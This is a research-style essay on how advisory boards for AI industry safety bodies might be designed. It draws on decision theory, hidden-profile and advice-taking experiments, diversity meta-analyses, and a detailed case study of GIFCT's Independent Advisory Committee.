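Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, showed that a rational decision maker may choose like-minded advisers, even if their advice is no easier to get and has no value in itself. Leaders who do this usually look vain or careless, but like-minded advisers are useful when they object. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser cannot.

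In an invented example, a company plans to release 100 models over several years. Ten are unsafe, but the company doesn't know which. A neutral adviser objects to eight of the unsafe models and 18 of the 90 safe ones. An adviser who shares the company's enthusiasm objects to only four unsafe models and one safe one.

If the company considers delaying a safe model as bad as releasing an unsafe one, it should ignore the neutral adviser, because following her advice would prevent eight unsafe releases but delay 18 safe models. It should follow the enthusiast, whose advice would prevent four unsafe releases and delay one safe model. The neutral adviser catches twice as many unsafe models, but only 31% of her objections are correct, compared with 80% of his.

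The answer changes if releasing an unsafe model is much worse than delaying a safe one. If it is five times as bad, following the neutral adviser prevents harm equal to 40 delays and causes harm equal to 18, for a net gain of 22. Following the enthusiast gives a net gain of 19. A company that loses sales from every delay may care about delays much more than the public does, so the adviser who is most useful to the company may not be the one the public would choose.

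This conflicts with the case for diversity. A company has most reason to discount warnings from people who weigh harms differently than it does. If it appoints people it trusts instead, it will take their objections more seriously, but it may never hear about harms that neither they nor its staff consider important. A company that wants both useful technical advice and public approval might therefore consult sympathetic specialists in private and announce a varied board in public. The Frontier Model Forum worked with biosafety experts and appears never to have appointed the board it promised. That fits this pattern, but it could also have happened because a small organisation ran short of time.

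The same reasoning makes a critic's approval valuable. If a campaigner who opposes most releases supports one, people have good reason to take notice. The company therefore has a reason to want her on the board for her endorsements, even if it plans to ignore her objections.

Migrow and colleagues found that a leader's best choice of advisers can change more than once as the better-informed adviser's aims move away from the leader's. When two advisers both want roughly what the leader wants, the leader should consult both. If the expert's aims differ more, the leader may do better to drop the loyal adviser, because the expert is more truthful when consulted alone. If they differ more still, the leader should consult only the loyal adviser. The model is about political leaders, and an industry safety body has several companies to please, but the result gives a reason to doubt that adding another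 viewpoint always improves a board.

### Ethics washing and the cost of ignoring advice

Critics argue that companies create advisory boards because the boards deflect scrutiny and require little of them. A company that can refuse all advice has to do little more than pay fees and hold a few meetings. In return, it can point to the board when journalists or legislators ask who is watching it, and respected critics who join may become less willing to attack it in public. On this view, a board can be worse than none because it weakens the demand for binding rules. Schuett and colleagues use the term "ethics washing" for ethics principles that serve mainly as a public relations tool, and they note that a company could use celebrity board members in a similar way.

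A public board makes advice harder to ignore. A company that rejects an unknown employee's warning may face no consequences. If a well-known board publishes the same warning, customers and legislators learn that the company knew of the danger. Schuett and colleagues write that the resulting pressure can include public outcry, resignations from the board, employees threatening to leave and shareholder activism. They think employees' threats could be especially serious at companies that struggle to hire enough talented staff. Even a company that set up a board purely for its reputation may later have to listen to the board to protect that reputation.

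The strength of this reply depends on how much the advice would cost to follow. If following a recommendation costs $1 million and publicly refusing it would do $5 million of damage to the company's reputation, the company has a reason to follow it. If the board asks for a delay that would cost $200 million, the same damage is unlikely to change the decision. Publicity could therefore lead to many inexpensive changes without affecting the decisions that matter most for safety. The risk of publicity also gives the company a reason to appoint members who are unlikely to speak out and to ask them uncontroversial questions.

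Theory does not settle whether companies create boards mainly for show. But it suggests that outsiders can judge a company's good faith better by the board's powers than by the variety of its members' backgrounds. A company that only wants the appearance of oversight has no reason to give the board powers that could embarrass the company later, such as control over the board's own membership or the right to publish.

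### Choices that decide how much advice is worth

The design guide by Schuett and colleagues covers boards that advise one company, including boards made up of its own employees and boards whose decisions can bind it. The guide relies on arguments and examples, and does not measure any board's effects. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a board could influence the company's research agenda, for instance by asking for more work on safety. They write that this would be easier if the board had direct contact with the company's directors and the directors were willing to act. Advisers to an industry safety body would usually lack that direct contact.

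#### Who appoints the members

A company's directors can choose an ethics board's first members themselves or set up a committee to do it. Meta used a committee for its Oversight Board, a body of outsiders that reviews content decisions on Facebook and Instagram. Schuett and colleagues generally favour a committee because a bad first choice can destroy a board. They say a board is more independent if it selects its own later members, since a company that controls appointments can gradually change the board's direction. For the same reason, they argue that nobody should be able to remove members over the substance of their decisions.

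Calvert's reasoning suggests that companies left to themselves will choose people who think as they do. If each member company of an industry safety body can veto candidates, the board may also be limited to people no company objects to. An outside appointments committee would avoid this, but if the board then chose all its own successors, it could become as uniform as the staff it was supposed to challenge.

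Schuett and colleagues recommend diversity in gender, race and geography, and adequate representation of historically marginalised communities. They expect most boards to need technical, ethical and legal expertise too. They also note that directors and managers may take senior people more seriously, which matters most when a board can only advise. This creates another trade-off, because managers may find it easier to listen to a senior executive from a related industry, but that executive may be less likely to offer an unfamiliar view.

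#### What members may see

An external board depends on public information and whatever the company decides to share. Schuett and colleagues warn that the company may withhold or misrepresent facts, send them late, or bury them in long documents. This reverses the roles in Sobel and Crawford's model, because the company is now the better-informed sender and its advisers have to judge how much to believe.

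Company employees on an internal board can get information more easily than external members, but they have less protection if they cause trouble, and management can disband the board. External members can rely less on management for information by building relationships with trusted employees and checking sources against each other. Schuett and colleagues expect internal auditors and external reviewers to provide the most objective information. Reports from management may be too optimistic, and those from whistleblowers too negative.

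Advisers to an industry safety body have a harder time getting information because its members compete. A company may be willing to show test results to its own advisers under a confidentiality agreement but not to a board that also advises its rivals. Some results could also help someone build a weapon. The European Union's Scientific Panel has a formal procedure for requesting AI companies' documents through a regulator, which a private board would lack. Member companies could agree on what they must disclose and who settles disputes, but they would have to write this into the founding documents. Otherwise each company could decide case by case, and would be most tempted to refuse when its results were bad.

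Members also need time to read what they receive. In the examples Schuett and colleagues collected in 2023, no external board seemed to require full-time work. The police technology company Axon held two official meetings a year with its ethics board. A board that can meet only when the company calls it may miss an emergency.

#### Who pays

If a company pays its board directly, it can threaten to cut its funding when it dislikes the advice. Schuett and colleagues prefer an indirect arrangement such as Meta's, in which the company funds a trust several years in advance and the trust funds the body that contracts with the board's members. Philanthropists could also pay, though they may have their own ideas about what the board should study.

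Independence on this scale is expensive. The Oversight Board's annual budget was $20 million, nearly seven times the Frontier Model Forum's operating revenue in fiscal 2025. A board that meets a few times a year needs much less. Axon paid its board members $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 per meeting attended and travel costs, and staff from an outside organisation did research and drafted reports. An industry safety body could afford something similar. Its member companies could pay several years' fees in advance, so that no single company could punish the board by withholding its share.

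Unpaid service would save money but would exclude people who cannot afford to work for free, particularly delegates from small community groups, who are among those a representative board most needs.

#### Whether anyone can read the advice

The reply to the charge of ethics washing works only if people outside the company learn what the board recommended. According to Schuett and colleagues, Axon's ethics board published two annual reports, while the Oversight Board keeps its minutes private but has sometimes let reporters attend meetings.

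If a board published everything, companies would share less with members who might repeat it, and a delegate with an audience to satisfy may find it harder to compromise. A board can avoid most of these problems by keeping its discussions confidential and publishing its recommendations, with dangerous details removed. The board should decide when to publish. If the company decides, it can release the advice it follows and keep the rest secret, and the board will then appear highly influential in the public record.

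#### Whether the company must answer

Schuett and colleagues discuss binding decisions and public pressure, but not the duty to respond, which lies between the two. A company can agree by contract to obey an external board, though the worst legal consequence of a breach is contractual liability. In 2023 the only ethics board they knew of with binding powers was the Oversight Board, whose decisions about content were binding. They expect binding boards to be more effective and many companies to oppose them for that reason.

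A duty to respond to advice is much less demanding. It makes advice harder to ignore quietly, though a company can still write an answer that avoids the point. To prevent this, the rules could require the company to reply to each recommendation separately and state what it will do and when.

A company's reasons for refusing advice also help outsiders understand the disagreement. If a company rejects a request for more biological testing because it thinks the risk is small, other specialists can examine its evidence. If it agrees about the risk but considers the delay too costly, more evidence will not settle the dispute, which is about whose interests should come first.

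## Experiments on diverse groups and on taking advice

A diverse advisory board can improve a company's decisions only if its members share what they know with one another and the company then changes its mind. Psychologists have tested these two steps separately. In one kind of experiment, they divide facts among the members of a group and see whether they share them. In another, they give one person an adviser's estimate and see how far that person's own estimate moves towards it.

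### The hidden-profile experiment

Suppose a board of three must advise a company whether to release a model or delay it. There are seven reasons to delay (A to G) and four to release (W to Z), all equally strong. The members know different ones.

| Member | Known reasons to delay | Known reasons to release |
|---|---|---|
| Biologist | A, B, C | W, X, Y, Z |
| Security researcher | A, D, E | W, X, Y, Z |
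| Lawyer | A, F, G | W, X, Y, Z |
| All three together | A to G | W to Z |

Each member knows the same four reasons to release but only three of the seven reasons to delay, so each arrives in favour of release. If they shared everything they knew, they would recommend delay. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because no member can identify the best option from her own facts alone.

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) tested whether groups find the best option when it is hidden. Students met in groups of four to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. The researchers wrote 16 facts about each candidate. Candidate A had eight good points, B and C had four each, and all three had four bad points.

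In some groups, every student read all the facts about the candidates. In the others, each student read all of candidate A's bad points but only two of his eight good ones, a different two each. In some of these groups, each student also read all of B's good points but only one of the bad ones, which made B look best. The students privately noted their preferences, handed back the descriptions, and then discussed the candidates until they agreed.

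Of the 18 groups in which everyone had read everything, 83% chose A. Of the 38 groups with divided facts, only 18% did, although each group had all the facts between them and the students knew that other members might have different information. Where the facts favoured B, discussion raised his support from 61% of members to 75%. In all seven groups with divided facts that chose A, at least two members had preferred him before the discussion.

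Later experiments have mostly found the same thing. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined the results of 65 hidden-profile studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, they found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when members held different facts than when every member had all the facts.

### Why groups fail to pool what they know

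Simple probability explains part of the failure. Suppose each member of a four-person group has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact she knows. A fact that only one member knows then has a 30% chance of coming up, while a fact that all four know has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴). Stasser and Titus also expected people to recall and argue for facts that suit the option they already prefer. After the discussions, students in the groups with divided facts remembered more good points about the winner than before, but not significantly more of his bad points, many of which would have been new to them.

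Sharing every fact may not be enough either. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people their own set of facts and then a record of a discussion in which all the information came out. The participants still hardly ever found the best option. As the title suggests, people judge new facts partly by whether they fit their initial view.

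Lightle, Kagel and Arkes tested whether groups choose badly because students don't care enough about imaginary candidates. They gave all members of a group the same preferences and a financial incentive to choose well. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* reports that groups still chose an inferior option most of the time.

Experience does not seem to help much. *Quality of group decisions by board members* (Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues, 2021) reports the same experiment with 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations. In groups of three, they chose a manager from three candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, but each participant read only three of the good points and all three bad ones. In a trial run, eight other board members read all the facts, and all eight picked this candidate. Only eight of the 42 groups that reached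 a decision (19%) chose the best candidate, about the same share as among the students in 1985.

The board members were also fairly confident that they had chosen well, but their confidence was unrelated to whether they had. In 35 groups, at least two of the three members preferred the same candidate before the discussion, and 29 of those groups chose that candidate. The conditions were hard because participants returned their papers before a discussion of at most 15 minutes. Members of a real board can bring notes, but they also have far more to read.

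### What this implies for a board that seldom meets

An AI company usually sends all its advisers the same briefing, so every member knows what it contains. Other knowledge belongs to a single member, such as what the biologist knows about laboratory work or the lawyer about liability. If the briefing makes a release look safe, the members may arrive agreeing with the company and spend the meeting discussing the briefing, even if the company has hidden nothing.

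Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch's *Information Sharing and Team Performance* combined 72 studies covering 4,795 groups. It found that groups that shared more information performed better in every kind of setting it compared, but it is less clear how to get a group to share more.

Disagreement before the meeting may help. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues studied 135 groups of three and found that groups whose members initially disagreed made better decisions than groups whose members all preferred the same inferior option. But when Stasser and Titus split their students between B and C, those groups did no better at finding A. In seven groups in the Dutch experiment, each member preferred a different candidate, so one member of each group must have preferred the best candidate, yet none of these groups chose that candidate.

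Formal procedures have a mixed record too. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups with a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to attack the favoured option, made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but had more personal conflict. Coffeng and colleagues had some groups assign an advocate to each candidate and others fill in a table of pros and cons. Three of these 21 groups found the best candidate, compared with five of the 21 groups without a procedure, a difference small enough to be chance. Those who used a procedure still felt that they had weighed the pros and cons more thoroughly. A company could likewise overestimate how much a well-run board meeting had improved its decisions.

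A further problem is that members of boards that meet only two or three times a year may remain near-strangers. In *Group composition and decision making* (Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale), groups tried to identify the culprit in a criminal case. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues. When different members held the critical clues, groups in which at least two members knew each other did best, because they pooled information while the strangers merely combined their opinions. More time together may not help, however, since Coffeng and colleagues cite other work in which familiarity went with less sharing of information. Meeting by video may do little harm. According to *Zoom and its Discontents*, Lu and colleagues found that groups working through computers shared private facts and made decisions about as well as groups in a room. Enlarging the board may not help either,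 because larger groups in hidden-profile studies have tended to talk longer and spend more of that time on facts everyone already knows.

An advisory board has an advantage over these groups because its members don't have to agree. Each specialist could write down her concerns before hearing the others' views, and the board could send the company all of them along with any joint recommendation. This would also preserve the separate estimates that the diversity prediction theorem depends on. The lawyer's two facts would then reach the company's managers, though the managers could still read the list with a preference already in mind. None of these experiments tested this arrangement.

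### Diversity and performance in working teams

Hidden-profile experiments are deliberately difficult because the facts that everyone knows favor the wrong answer. Researchers compare real teams to see whether diverse ones do better in ordinary work. *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) combined 2,638 results from 615 reports, after a search in 13 languages. It expressed each result as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship.

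| Kind of diversity | What the studies mostly measured | Number of results | Average correlation with performance (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | Gender and age | 1,105 | 0.014 (0.001 to 0.026) |
| Cognitive | Level of education and subject of degree | 747 | 0.020 (0.001 to 0.039) |
| Job-related | Length of service and job function | 786 | 0.042 (0.025 to 0.058) |

All three averages are positive but well below 0.1. Wallrich and colleagues had decided before collecting the data that any correlation below that level would be too small to matter. Even job-related diversity accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation in performance. If diversity and performance both follow a bell curve, a team with more job-related diversity than the median has about a 51% chance of performing better than the median team, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

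Wallrich and colleagues estimate that 80% of the underlying correlations lie between −0.17 and 0.22, so diversity goes with clearly better performance in some settings and clearly worse performance in others. The correlation was somewhat stronger in research and development teams (0.058) than in other teams (0.020). For cognitive and job-related diversity, it was also stronger on complex tasks, though still below 0.1. Setting priorities for AI safety is complex and resembles research more than production, so these small correlations are probably the most relevant ones for an advisory board.

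One possible explanation is that the benefits and drawbacks of diversity roughly cancel out. Varied members bring more knowledge but may also divide into camps. Traylor, Dinh and colleagues studied this tendency to divide in *It's about the process, not the product*, a meta-analysis of 38,304 teams. They found that members of demographically diverse teams were more inclined to sort one another into social categories.

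Most of the evidence in the 2024 meta-analysis is observational. Researchers typically measured a team's diversity and performance at about the same time, without assigning anyone to a team. A successful firm may attract applicants from more fields, in which case performance would lead to diversity rather than the reverse. Managers may also give their most diverse teams the hardest problems, which would hide a real benefit. Experiments were rare and mostly took place in artificial laboratory settings, although their results did not differ significantly from those of the other studies. Wallrich and colleagues argue that the weak correlations are still informative, because a strong and general effect should have shown up.

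In the meta-analysis, "cognitive diversity" mostly means that people studied different subjects or for different lengths of time, which is a rough guide to how they think. None of the three categories measures diversity of representation, so the meta-analysis provides little evidence on whether a delegate from a patients' group would change a company's priorities. Nearly half of the results also came from management teams, which can carry out their own decisions, while advisers have to persuade someone else.

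### How far people move towards advice

In a judge-adviser experiment, a participant (the judge) makes an estimate, hears an adviser's estimate and then gives a final answer. Researchers measure the adviser's effect with the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a manager thinks that 20 out of 100 novices could complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with a model's help. An adviser says 60, and the manager changes his estimate to 32. He has moved 12 points out of a possible 40, so the weight he gave the advice is 12/40, or 0.3. A weight of 0 means that he ignored the advice, 0.5 that he moved halfway towards it, and 1 that he accepted it completely. If the adviser had also said 20, the formula would not work because it would divide by zero.

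The initial estimate shows what the judge thought before receiving advice, which is information companies seldom reveal about their own decisions. Giving advice a high weight is not always better. If the true number is 50, the manager's final estimate is 18 too low, and he would have been only 10 too low if he had averaged his original estimate with the advice. If the true number is 25, he should have stayed closer to his original 20.

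Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people usually give an adviser's opinion less weight than their own (a weight below 0.5). A common explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but see only the adviser's conclusion. The participants did distinguish good advisers from poor ones, but an adviser could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. This is a problem for AI safety advisers, who look wrong if they warn against a release and it goes ahead without incident, even if the risk was real. If the company heeds the warning, nobody finds out whether the release would have caused harm.

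People tend to give more weight to advisers with relevant expertise, to advice they have paid for, and to advisers who reach the same conclusion independently. A board's unanimous recommendation may not deserve the extra weight that independent agreement does, because one confident member may have persuaded the others. Payment may also matter less in a company than in an experiment, because participants in experiments spend their own money or points, while a manager who receives a board's advice may never notice its fees in the budget.

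### Power and advice

Managers have much more power over a company's products than their advisers do, and power seems to make people listen less. *The Detrimental Effects of Power on Confidence, Advice Taking, and Accuracy*, by See, Morrison and colleagues (2011), combines a workplace survey with laboratory studies. In the survey, employees with more power took less advice, according to their co-workers. In two experiments, participants who were made to feel more powerful than others also relied less on advice. Greater confidence in their own judgment explained part of the effect. In the last experiment, the powerful participants' final answers were also less accurate.

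*Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) found that participants who did not feel powerful gave experts' advice more weight than novices', but those who felt powerful discounted experts and novices alike, apparently in part because they felt they were competing with their advisers. These participants gave experts more weight again when the researchers encouraged them to see the relationship as cooperative.

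If this carries over to companies, appointing better-qualified advisers may achieve little when executives feel powerful and see them as opponents. A friendlier relationship might help, but it could also make the advisers less willing to object. The experiments measured only how far people moved towards an estimate, and a board that drops its hardest recommendations to stay on good terms with executives could still score well.

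Advisers to an industry safety body have to persuade both its operating board and its member companies. Suppose the board and the companies both start with an estimate of 20, and the advisers say 60. If the board gives the advice a weight of 0.3, its estimate rises to 32. If the companies then give the board's new estimate the same weight, theirs rises only to 23.6, which is 9% of the way to the advisers' figure. Real organisations don't average numbers this neatly, but advice can lose influence each time someone passes it on.

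### What the laboratory leaves out

The weight on advice measures a change in belief, but a company's managers can believe everything in a recommendation and still reject it because of the cost. High stakes could also make advice more influential, since an executive facing a possible disaster has more reason to listen than a student guessing at dates.

Most experiments last about an hour, and nobody outside learns what the participants decided. Company advisers and executives may deal with one another for years, long enough for advisers to build a track record and for executives to learn whose objections they can safely ignore. Publicity might also make executives take advice they privately doubt. A judge-adviser experiment would not detect this effect because outsiders don't see the judge's decision.

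The experiments also need a right answer. Stasser and Titus decided which candidate was best by counting the good and bad points, which other students had rated beforehand, and they acknowledged that "best" meant only best supported by the group's information. Researchers could not check an answer in this way in a dispute over which harms matter most. A company that listens to a patients' delegate, understands her and still disagrees has not necessarily made the mistake these experiments measure.

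## A published record of advice and replies

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body that Google, Meta and Microsoft help to run, takes advice from an Independent Advisory Committee. The three companies also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which promised similar advisers but never announced any. Two of the GIFCT committee's annual reports and one written reply from the companies are public.

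Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced GIFCT on 26 June 2017, according to GIFCT's *Who We Are*. Israel Hayom's *Tech online anti-terror group issues concern over Hamas content* (2024) recounts that American and European governments had been pressing for action on extremist content. GIFCT became an independent non-profit after a gunman live-streamed his 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand.

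GIFCT's best-known tool is a database of hashes, or digital fingerprints, of images, videos and documents. When a member finds an attack video, it can add the video's hash so that other members can search their own services for matches. In its review of 2024, GIFCT (2025) reported that the database held about 408,000 distinct items. GIFCT also runs a procedure to alert members when footage of an attack may spread online.

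GIFCT resembles an AI industry safety body in several ways. Company staff sit on its operating board, and its members fund it, contributing $3.2 million in 2024, close to the Frontier Model Forum's revenue. GIFCT cannot make a member remove anything, because each company decides what to do about a match. But technology companies largely agree that footage of a massacre should come down, and removing it costs them little, while delaying an AI model can cost a great deal. Advisers at GIFCT therefore probably have an easier job than advisers to an AI safety body would.

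### The committee's rules

GIFCT's *Terms of Reference* task the committee with recommending priorities and assessing progress on them. The copy online in January 2026 still described the rules as a draft. That copy is later than both of the committee's published reports, so some of the rules may not have applied when the committee wrote those reports.

At least 60% of the members of GIFCT's Independent Advisory Committee must come from non-governmental entities. The committee's *Annual Report 2024 and Forward Plan for 2025*, delivered in March 2025, reports ten members from civil society, two from international organisations and eight from governments. If the international organisations count as non-governmental, the committee met its quota exactly, with 12 of 20 members. If they don't, the share was 50% and the committee missed its quota.

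The rules also set a range for each kind of seat: 12 to 15 for non-governmental members, two or three for intergovernmental bodies and six to eight for governments. If intergovernmental bodies count towards the quota, every permitted combination meets it, since the lowest possible share is 14 out of 22 (64%). If they do not count, the share can fall to 12 out of 23 (52%). This suggests the drafters meant to count them. But GIFCT's governance page groups them with governments and describes the two together as a minority of the committee. If they are grouped that way, the committee of March 2025 had no civil society majority.

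The choice matters because the intergovernmental members are the European Commission's home affairs department and the United Nations' counter-terrorism directorate. Both answer to governments, so a campaigner worried about state censorship would be unlikely to see them as allies.

Academics also may not outnumber other civil society members. Without this rule, GIFCT could fill the non-governmental seats with terrorism researchers and leave out people affected by terrorism or by the removal of lawful posts. Readers cannot easily check whether the rule is followed, because nine of the ten civil society members GIFCT listed in August 2026 sat as individuals, and the list did not name their employers. Governments hold seats as governments, so the committee clearly represents a range of states, but most of its civil society members need only speak for themselves.

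The committee's chair sits on the operating board without a vote and cannot represent a member company or a government. Committee members elect the chair, and the board endorses their choice. GIFCT pays the chair as a contractor and employs the committee's secretariat. The other committee members are volunteers, though those from outside government can claim expenses.

The committee must meet at least once a quarter, early enough to comment two weeks before each board meeting. Members who attend fewer than three meetings a year lose their seats. GIFCT's staff must send the committee relevant board papers beforehand, and the board must provide summarised minutes. Staff must answer other requests for information as far as possible. By the end of September each year, the committee should deliver a report that recommends priorities for the next year and assesses progress on the last set.

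Advisers should not normally seek grants from GIFCT, and they must withdraw from discussions that affect their own finances or their employer's. The policy does not apply when a member company hires an adviser for a specialised project that needs their expertise, so advisers can have financial ties to the companies whose priorities they are supposed to question.

The committee can expel a member for damaging GIFCT's reputation if two thirds of its members agree. Leaving the vote to fellow advisers protects critics from the companies, but the rule is broad enough to cover a member who attacks GIFCT in the press.

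The operating board must issue "a formal response and structured feedback" to the annual report and to any other recommendations. The rules set no deadline and do not require the board to publish its response or to answer each recommendation separately. The committee described a slightly stronger duty in March 2025, when it wrote that the board and GIFCT may ignore its advice if they explain why.

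### The 2023 report and the board's reply

GIFCT's Independent Advisory Committee delivered its first formal annual report, the *Independent Advisory Committee Annual Report* (2023), on 30 September 2023. The committee wrote that its relations with the board had improved but that it often could not tell what had happened to its advice. GIFCT's staff acknowledged recommendations quickly, but the committee didn't know which ones the board had accepted. GIFCT had also chosen a new executive director without consulting the committee, despite repeated requests, and had not used its advice on the design of the 2022 and 2023 summits.

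The committee admitted that its own advice had sometimes been late. Governments contributed actively, but some civil society members gave less feedback because they lacked capacity. The committee added that these members tended to lose motivation when the board was slow to respond or did not explain how it had used their input. A weak duty to respond can therefore affect who gives advice as well as how it is used, since volunteers from small organisations have the most reason to stop.

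In 2025 the committee said that the 2023 report contained 31 recommendations. The report's own numbering gives between 25 and 30, depending on how one counts sub-points, so any adoption rate based on it would be approximate. The table tracks five of the recommendations on membership, governance and transparency.

| Recommendation in 2023 | Board's reply | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit smaller and higher-risk platforms, and more from outside North America and Europe | Agreed on expansion and asked the committee to suggest higher-risk companies | Membership grew, but by March 2025 the committee saw little gain in variety |
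| Give a smaller platform a seat on the operating board by mid-2024 | Did not mention the deadline | New bylaws in summer 2024, and two new companies on the board for 2026 |
| State in writing which advice the board accepts, how it will use it, and why it rejects the rest | Agreed that communication should keep improving | No published reply to the committee's next report by August 2026 |
| Discuss expected challenges to transparency in GIFCT's transparency reports | Called the idea very interesting and said GIFCT would consider it | The report on 2024 closes with plans for 2025, but they do not cover such challenges |
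| Assess members' capacity to moderate extremist content | Said that the committee should not scrutinise individual members | The committee did not list this among the areas of progress in March 2025 |

Neil Potts of Meta and Courtney Gregoire of Microsoft, the board's chairs for 2023 and 2024, signed the reply. They agreed with much of the report but answered it topic by topic, leaving several specific requests unanswered. On governance, they wrote that GIFCT's structure kept it focused on its core mission, but they did not tell the committee whether the board would meet the deadline for a new member.

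One of the board's replies suggests that it had not read the committee's report closely. The committee had written that academics and civil society members were attending GIFCT's working groups more often, while technology companies were sometimes absent or silent. The board acknowledged that attendance needed to improve, "particularly from academia and civil society members", the groups the committee had praised. Despite this reply, GIFCT fixed the problem the committee had raised. The committee reported in March 2025 that technology companies were taking a larger part in the working groups, and by GIFCT's figures they supplied 26% of the participants in 2024.

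The sharpest disagreement was over the conduct of member companies. The committee wrote that certain platforms had greatly reduced their ability to moderate extremist content, and that some members were not meeting the basic commitment to deal with it. It wanted GIFCT to assess members' moderation staff, technology and policies. GIFCT's operating board replied that the committee "is not a scrutiny body for members", and that membership did not require companies to engage with the committee.

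The board's concern was reasonable, because companies join GIFCT voluntarily and some might leave if outside advisers could question them about their failures. But in this recommendation the committee had asked GIFCT to do the assessing, rather than asking to do it itself. GIFCT also affects the public mainly through what its members do. Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy that reviewed GIFCT's effects on human rights, made the same point when it stressed that member companies needed to be transparent. An AI industry safety body that set the same limit as the board would let its advisers discuss biological risk in general but not ask whether a particular member had tested its latest model properly.

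### Recruiting different companies

GIFCT had 24 members when the committee wrote its 2023 report. GIFCT reported that six members joined in 2024, for a total of 33, while the committee counted seven new members and a total of 32. Membership grew by either count, as the committee had recommended.

GIFCT's membership grew less in the ways the committee cared about most. In March 2025 the committee wrote that many members were subsidiaries of other companies, and that the newcomers had added little variety in geography, language or size. The newcomers also weren't platforms with a lot of terrorist content. The committee accepted that many higher-risk platforms may not want to join, so the shortfall is not clear evidence that GIFCT ignored its advice.

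The board's reply seems to have influenced the committee here. The board had asked for the names of specific companies, and in its plan for 2025 the committee promised to recommend specific companies each year for GIFCT to approach. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) lists seven companies that joined that year: Anthropic, SoundCloud, Roblox, TikTok, GitHub, Snap and 4D Hype. Roblox fits the committee's repeated request for gaming platforms, but GitHub is one more subsidiary, owned by Microsoft. There is no public list of the committee's suggestions to compare with these names.

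### How the operating board grew

The companies eventually enlarged the operating board, as the advisers had recommended. This is the clearest case of a recommendation the companies carried out, and it shows how hard it is to attribute such changes to the advisers.

The idea predates the committee's annual reports. In July 2021, BSR (2021) concluded that a board of four founding companies was not sustainable over the medium to long term. It recommended that GIFCT consider moving to multi-stakeholder decision-making in two years' time. It also wanted GIFCT to clarify and strengthen the committee's role.

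Two years later the board still consisted of the founders. In September 2023 the committee pointed out that the board's bylaws called for additional members. It proposed adding a smaller platform by mid-2024 at the latest, because it feared the matter would lose priority without a deadline. In April 2024 GIFCT's website described a board that included at least one rotating company from the wider membership, but the committee's later report listed only founders as board members.

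The committee had also raised the more basic question of whether GIFCT was run by technology companies for technology companies or was a multi-stakeholder forum. If it was the latter, the committee argued, the board should include members from outside the industry. The committee wanted a written answer by the end of 2023. By August 2024 GIFCT was calling itself "a tech-led initiative", and it has since added only companies to the board.

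The board revised its bylaws in the summer of 2024. According to the committee, the new rules allowed five to seven members, including at least one small platform. That August, Israel Hayom relayed a Sunday Times report about unrest within GIFCT over the board seat held by X, formerly Twitter, which had cut back its moderation after Elon Musk took over. The board initially shrank, however. By March 2025 X had left, and only Meta, Microsoft and YouTube remained.

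In December 2025 GIFCT (2025) announced that its members had elected Discord and Twitch to the board for 2026, about 18 months after the committee's deadline. Neither is an obvious choice for a seat meant to give small platforms a voice, since Amazon owns Twitch and Discord is a very large service. GIFCT now describes a board of three founders and up to two elected companies, so the founders keep a majority. The elected members must win their seats again each year.

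If the recommendation was simply to add companies, GIFCT adopted it late, but if it was to include a small platform, whether GIFCT adopted it depends on what counts as small. GIFCT also presented the change as carrying out BSR's assessment, and said that expanding the board beyond the four founders was a key recommendation. That describes part of BSR's concern, but BSR had also asked GIFCT to consider giving outsiders a share in decisions.

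It is less clear whether the committee influenced the change. GIFCT wrote that BSR's recommendation echoed the committee's advice and that the new governance structure reflected both. But the bylaws already required more members, so the board might have added them without any advice. It also had other reasons to add them. GIFCT has been trying since 2021 to raise more money from companies other than its founders, and companies may pay more readily when they can elect part of the board. After X left, the board needed new members just to return to its old size.

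The committee could still have affected the timing. Its 2023 report came less than a year before the new bylaws and followed three months of discussions about governance with the board's chair. But the board missed the deadline, and GIFCT has not published the minutes or drafts that might show what the advice changed. The public record supports, at most, the conclusion that the committee helped keep an existing commitment on the agenda.

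An earlier case offers better evidence of influence, although the evidence comes from the committee's own chair. In *Letter from Independent Advisory Committee Chair, Bjørn Ihler*, Ihler (2021) wrote that the committee had pointed out the need for broader rules on what belonged in the hash database and had set up a working group to draft them. GIFCT then extended the database to documents such as attackers' manifestos. Because the advisers did some of the work themselves, GIFCT would probably not have ended up with the same rules without them. The practical effect may have been modest, since at the end of 2024 the database held about 200 distinct items from PDF documents, compared with 330,000 images and 78,000 videos. However, a single manifesto can inspire several attacks.

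### From 31 recommendations to three priorities

For 2025, the committee replaced its long list of recommendations with three priorities: making GIFCT more valuable to a wider range of members, improving members' tools for responding to terrorist content, and identifying new threats. It chose them to match GIFCT's 2025–2027 strategic plan, which the operating board had adopted in summer 2024 with some input from the committee.

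The committee argued that a few important goals would make its work more effective and its progress easier to measure. This is plausible, since its members are volunteers and the 2023 report had asked for changes ranging from board papers to the format of the annual summit. A board that receives 31 requests can accept the easy ones and still seem responsive, but failing to act on one of three is more obvious. GIFCT's staff already had to work on the strategic plan, so advice about the plan was also more likely to reach someone who could use it.

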